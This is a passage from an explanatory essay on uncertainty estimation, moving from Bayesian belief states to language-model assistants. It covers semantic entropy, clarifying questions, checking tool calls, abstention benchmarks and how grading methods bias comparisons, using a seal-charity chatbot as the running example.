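A Bayesian can reply that these users are asking about other unknowns, which the theorem also covers. The engineer wants to know where a photograph came from, and Bayes' rule turns the density ratio into a probability, such as the 8% for a night photograph when one photograph in 100 is a stray. The labeler's unknowns are future photographs and labels, her action is choosing which photographs the expert labels, and her loss is the program's future errors plus the expert's fee. A complete belief state (a joint distribution over inputs, sources, labels and future data) would therefore be enough to answer every question in this dispute. Even the cautious builder could act on it if he told the Bayesian how much he dislikes risk.

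The reply is logically right, although each user would still have to compute a different score from the shared beliefs. Whether anyone can build such a belief state is a separate question, and the difficulty of building one differs by task.

The archive lacks evidence about unfamiliar inputs because it contains no strays. An engineer who believed that night photographs were equally common in both sources would put the chance of a stray at 1% instead of 8%, and she would find no evidence against that estimate in the archive. A weather service can check its 30% forecasts against how often it rains, but accurate forecasts of the label don't show that a program's beliefs about unseen sources are accurate. Simeone applies the same condition to Bayesian decisions in general, writing that the expected utility is reliable only if the assumed family of models and the prior are valid.

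For new labels, the program has to predict both the data and its own response to them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that a common approximation assumes an update by Bayes' rule, but a real network will be retrained by its ordinary procedure and may respond quite differently. Even with exact updates, the paper's long-run estimates were poor when data were scarce, so the belief state was least reliable when the labeler most needed advice.

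Methods can come closer to the ideal on small problems, because the tabular foundation models that Frey used can take in a hypothetical label without retraining. Even on these problems, estimating the value of each label directly did no better than a much simpler rule.

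## Language models and agents

A language model already outputs something close to a full forecast. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. But this forecast treats different wordings of the same answer, such as "A gray seal" and "It's a gray seal", as different outcomes, so a model can be confident of a fact and still give a low probability to each sentence that states it.

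Suppose the charity adds a chat assistant, built on a language model, that answers visitors' questions about an island and books boat trips there. The assistant could use an uncertainty estimate for at least six tasks, and success means something different for each.

| Task | Example | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch false statements | Flag a wrong date in a long answer | False statements score higher than true ones |
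| Decline to answer | Admit not knowing how many pups were born in 1950 | Many right answers and few wrong ones |
| Notice an ambiguous request | "When do the seals have their pups?", on an island with two species | Agreement with people about which requests are ambiguous |
| Ask or search | Ask which species, or look up the dates | A better final answer, minus the cost of the delay |
| Check a tool call | Hold back a booking for the wrong day | Wrong calls stopped, right ones carried out |
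| Tell the user how sure it is | "About 80% likely" | Right about 80% of the time |

The assistant's answers about the seal pups may vary between attempts because gray seals and harbor seals breed at different times, so it should ask which species the user means. Its answers about 1950 may also vary, but because it doesn't know, so it should search or decline to answer. A score that measures only how much the answers vary doesn't distinguish between these cases.

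### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and it has become a standard score for catching false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains the reason for it: uncertainty about individual tokens mixes doubt about the meaning of an answer with doubt about how to phrase it. Semantic entropy keeps only the doubt about meaning:

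1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and collect the answers.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A second model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "It's a gray seal" implies "It's a seal", but not the reverse, so these go into separate groups.
3. Give each group a probability. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the group's share of the answers, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in it.
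4. Compute the entropy of these group probabilities.

The table shows four questions, each with ten sampled answers, all worded differently. The entropy of the wordings is therefore ln 10, or 2.303 nats, for each question.

| Question | Meanings of the ten answers | Are they right? | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fact the model knows | Gray seal 10 | All right | 0 |
| A fact it is unsure of | Gray seal 6, harbor seal 3, ringed seal 1 | Six right | 0.898 |
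| A fact it has wrong | Ringed seal 10 | All wrong | 0 |
| "Name a bird that nests here" | Gull 4, tern 3, puffin 3 | All right | 1.089 |

The score works as intended in the first two rows. In the third, the model makes the same mistake every time, so the score is as low as when it gives the same correct answer every time. The fourth row has the highest score in the table, although the island has all three birds and every answer is right.

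*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) nevertheless calls the measure suitable for tasks with several valid answers. That is true if the valid answers are paraphrases of one another, because they then fall into the same group. If they differ in meaning, as the birds do, the score can't distinguish variety from error.

A benchmark cannot reveal this problem if every question has one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) therefore tests five models in four settings. In the first, uncertainty comes only from the model's lack of knowledge. The others add questions with several valid answers or ambiguous wording. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, cites evidence that measures of total uncertainty perform much worse when questions are ambiguous.

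One remedy is to pose several more specific versions of the question and see how the answers change. Suppose the assistant answers the question about the pups with "summer" half the time and "autumn" half the time, an entropy of 0.693 nats. If it always answers "autumn" for gray seals and "summer" for harbor seals, specifying the species removes all 0.693 nats, and the assistant should ask which species the visitor means. If its answers stay evenly split for each species, specifying the species removes none of the entropy, and the assistant should look up the dates.

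This is the formula for mutual information, with clarifications in place of models. *Mind the Ambiguity* calls disagreement between clarifications aleatoric because it comes from the question, while disagreement between models is conventionally called epistemic. The method is also slow. Ten answers to each of five clarifications take 50 generations, which is a problem for a medical assistant that has to reply quickly.

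### When the assistant may ask

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the two terms lose any fixed meaning in a conversation. If the assistant has to answer the question about pups now, it can't tell from the conversation which species the visitor means, so the uncertainty is irreducible. If the assistant may ask, it can remove the uncertainty with one question, even though the model and the conversation so far are the same.

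One could object that the visitor's reply creates a new input and leaves the uncertainty about the old one unchanged. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this as one consistent reading. They consider it equally reasonable to call uncertainty reducible as long as a further question or a search could resolve it. On this second reading, uncertainty becomes irreducible when the assistant stops asking, and reducible again if the assistant finds another question.

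To decide whether to ask, the assistant has to compare expected losses, because neither label determines the choice. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, asking has a loss of 0.1 because it tries the visitor's patience, and an answer for a known species is wrong 5% of the time.

- Answering now, with a coin flip between the species, has an expected loss of 0.50.
- Asking a visitor who knows the species has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.
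- If only 40% of visitors can tell the species apart, asking has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.42.

Asking is still worthwhile in the last case, but it would not be if it added a loss of 0.2, since the total loss would then be 0.52. The assistant could also give the dates for both species, which would be better still if the longer answer is little trouble for the visitor. So the right choice depends on what the visitor knows and how patient she is, and no measure of the model's uncertainty includes either.

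### Three proposals and the case against them

Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study uncertainty at three stages of a conversation. The first is the request, which may leave even the task open. If x is the conversation so far and t a possible task, the model's probability for the next token y is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) P(t | x), summed over the possible tasks

Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph without any instructions, and the assistant gives a 50% chance that she wants a translation, 30% a summary and 20% a correction. The entropy over tasks is 1.03 nats, even if the assistant could do all three perfectly.

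Requests can also leave out facts. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for example, depends on which country the user means. More training data can't supply a fact that only the user knows. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found ambiguities of this kind in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. They also cite a test in which the best model could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones with only 57% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%. That model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

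The second stage is asking the user for more information, which Kirchhof and colleagues call interactive learning. It resembles active learning, but it aims to improve the answer to the current question, not necessarily the model's answers to other questions. Another difference is that the information comes from a person, who may not have it or may give up after too many questions. An assistant that never asks must either cover every possibility in a long, vague answer or make an assumption without telling the user. Kirchhof and colleagues think a good assistant would be most helpful to people who find it hard to write a complete request, such as young students.

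At the third stage, the assistant tells the user about the uncertainty that remains. Traditionally, it gives a probability next to the answer, but it can also describe the competing answers, explain why it can't decide between them and suggest what would settle the question. Kirchhof and colleagues want a way to check that such a description is faithful. Much like a prediction set, the description should cover all the answers to which the model assigns high probability and as few others as possible. It also shouldn't just repeat a list of possibilities common in the training data. The wording also matters, because users may not take "perhaps" to mean the probability that the model attaches to it.

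Kirchhof and colleagues also consider the opposing view that a model could learn when to ask questions by imitating recorded conversations, without a theory of interactive learning. They agree that this mostly works where such records are plentiful, as with customer service agents who collect details for a form. But a model trained this way may ask for a detail the customer has already given, because that question usually comes next.

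Numbers also remain better than prose when another program reads them. A program that stops doubtful answers needs a score it can compare with a threshold. Kirchhof and colleagues expect an explanation to be more useful than a number for people, because users may blindly trust an answer with a high stated certainty. They cite user testimonies of such trust, but offer no experiment in which people made better decisions with explanations.

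### Checking a tool call

Many assistants can take actions as well as write text. In function calling, the model receives a list of functions, such as one that books a boat, and writes a call that names a function and the values to use. A wrong call can transfer money or delete data, so each call has to be checked before it runs.

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well different scores separate right function calls from wrong ones in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, using eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from a public benchmark and required one or more calls, sometimes with unnecessary functions on the list. The table shows average AUROCs. Its last column adds requests that the available function can't fulfill, where any call is a mistake.

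| Score | Possible requests | With impossible requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the whole call | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| The model's own judgment of whether its call is right | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Semantic entropy does well on ordinary questions, but on function calls it was no better than a score that requires only one generation. Ye and colleagues attribute this to how predictable function calls are. The average token had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, and the sampled outputs formed 3.4 groups on average instead of 6.4. In one example, a model added an argument that didn't belong in the call, and every other sample meant the same as the wrong call.

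Sampling can miss differences in a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model would write a particular call 99% of the time in one situation and 95% of the time in another. Ten samples all agree with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 in the first situation and 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 in the second. Semantic entropy is therefore zero in both more than half of the time, while the probability of the call is always lower in the second.

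Adapting semantic entropy to the task helped. The model usually used to judge whether two answers mean the same thing worked badly on code, so Ye and colleagues grouped only identical calls for the results in the table. Grouping calls that differ only in details such as argument order raised the AUROC on possible requests from 0.72 to 0.74. With 30 samples, or with more randomness, semantic entropy performed as well as or slightly better than the probability of the call on possible requests, but it stayed clearly behind when impossible requests were included.

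The score that was best for stopping wrong calls was also not the best calibrated. The calibration error was 0.147 for the probability of the whole call and 0.075 for that of the least likely token. Ye and colleagues reduced the whole-call error to 0.091 by counting only tokens where the model has a real choice, such as the function's name, and leaving out required punctuation. The AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, and the increase was not statistically significant.

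When the models abstained on the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty by this adapted score, accuracy on the rest rose from just under 92% to 96% for the simplest requests and from 79% to 86% for the hardest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm from a wrong call, since most of the calls held back would have been right. Among the hardest requests, about 60 of every 100 calls were right and carried out, and about 19 were right but stopped.

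Ye and colleagues also point out that an uncertainty estimate can work well on separate kinds of request but less well on a mixture. Suppose a correct short call has an uncertainty score of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.2, while a correct long call scores 0.5 and a wrong one 0.6. The AUROC is 1 for each kind but 0.75 for both together, because the wrong short call has a lower score than the correct long one. An assistant that uses one threshold for all requests has to handle the mixture. In their tests, however, the mixtures were about as easy as the separate kinds.

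### Declining to answer

A model can know a lot and still be bad at admitting what it doesn't know. The firm Artificial Analysis measures both with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions on 42 topics. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the net score adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores questions the model declines. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

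A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported how often models guessed when they didn't know the answer. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Carbon guessed more often than Argon even though it answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the same questions.

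Which model is best depends on how much a wrong answer lowers the score. Claude Opus 5.5's published net score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The table uses that figure to calculate what would happen if a wrong answer lowered the score by only a quarter of what a right answer adds.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Published net score | Score if errors cost a quarter |
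| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 47 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 61 |

Carbon leads on the published score, but Opus would lead if errors mattered less. A quiz player might choose Opus, and a hospital Carbon.

A low hallucination rate isn't a sufficient goal, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A model that behaves ideally can also have a high rate. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A calibrated model that is 60% sure of each of 100 questions should therefore answer them all, getting 60 right and 40 wrong for a net score of 20. Its hallucination rate will be 100%, because it declines none of the 40 questions it fails to answer correctly. The published rates show that the models behave very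 differently when they fail, but not how often guessing was the wrong choice.

An outside check could make an assistant decline more often, but consistent mistakes limit what a sampling score such as semantic entropy can achieve. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. All 700 right answers and 30 of the wrong ones have a semantic entropy of zero, while the other 270 wrong answers have higher scores. The AUROC is high, at 0.95, but even the strictest threshold that allows any answers lets through 730, of which about 4% are wrong, so the assistant can't meet an error limit of 1%.

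*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) points out that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee reliable abstention at strict safety limits. It combines entropy with a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. This generally improved both abstention and the detection of false answers. A probe can help because it learns from examples of actual errors, including those the model repeats every time.

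### How grading can favor the wrong score

Testing an uncertainty score on free text requires deciding which answers are right. Researchers often automate this by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that judging answers this way can change which uncertainty method ranks best.

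Suppose the reference answer is "gray seal", and a program accepts any answer whose overlap with it is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, lowers the score for every additional word.

| Answer | Words | Overlap | Graded | In fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Gray seal" | 2 | 1.00 | Right | Right |
| "Probably the ringed seal" | 4 | 0.33 | Wrong | Wrong |
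| "The species that breeds on the island is the gray seal" | 11 | 0.31 | Wrong | Right |

Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, has a true AUROC of 0.5, because the wrong answer is longer than one right answer and shorter than the other. With the program's grades, its AUROC is 1, because both answers graded wrong are longer than the one graded right. The program's grades also inflate the AUROC of the whole answer's probability, since every additional token lowers that probability.

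Santilli and colleagues prove that random grading errors only pull the AUROC toward 0.5 and favor no method, while errors that share a cause with the uncertainty score, such as answer length, systematically distort the comparison. They compared eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of grading, and found that the ranking of methods changed with the grading. Answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score when grading used word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when another language model did the grading.

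Santilli and colleagues also had four annotators grade each of 450 answers, and language-model judges agreed best with the annotators. But a judge can share a bias with the uncertainty score, particularly if the same model produces both, so they recommend checking any judge against human grades before using it on a new task. Ye and colleagues tested for such a bias by including the length of the call in their comparison. Its low AUROC suggests that their grading, which compares the structure of each call with a reference, didn't simply reward short calls.

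### Comparisons across language tasks

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares uncertainty scores on four targets: whether a short answer is correct, how good a long answer is, whether an answer is faithful to a supplied text, and refusal. Scores based on contradictions between sampled answers were useful for short answers and some long ones, but did less well on faithfulness and refusal. The paper concludes that the results vary mainly with the evaluation target, and that no score should serve as a universal hallucination detector. It tested only small open-weight models, so the ranking of scores may differ for leading models.

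*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) varies the subject matter instead. Almost all the methods it tested scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on the other datasets. The paper infers that uncertainty is harder to quantify in mathematics. But both measures in this comparison also depend on how many answers are right, so the lower scores may partly mean that the models were worse at mathematics. This is plausible because they had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

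In that study, two scores that measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another had the best average ranks. The probability of the whole answer ranked third overall and first among methods that need only one generation. It was also the best score for checking function calls, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* calls it a strong baseline. It is therefore the closest to a general-purpose score in these studies, although grading answers by word overlap can exaggerate its performance.

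The charity could reasonably start by using the probability a model assigns to its answer to decide when to decline to answer and when to check a booking. It would need something else to decide when to ask a visitor which seals she means, because an answer can have a low probability whether the question is unclear or the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The charity would also need a model that reveals its token probabilities. If a service returns only text, the charity would have to sample several answers and compare them.
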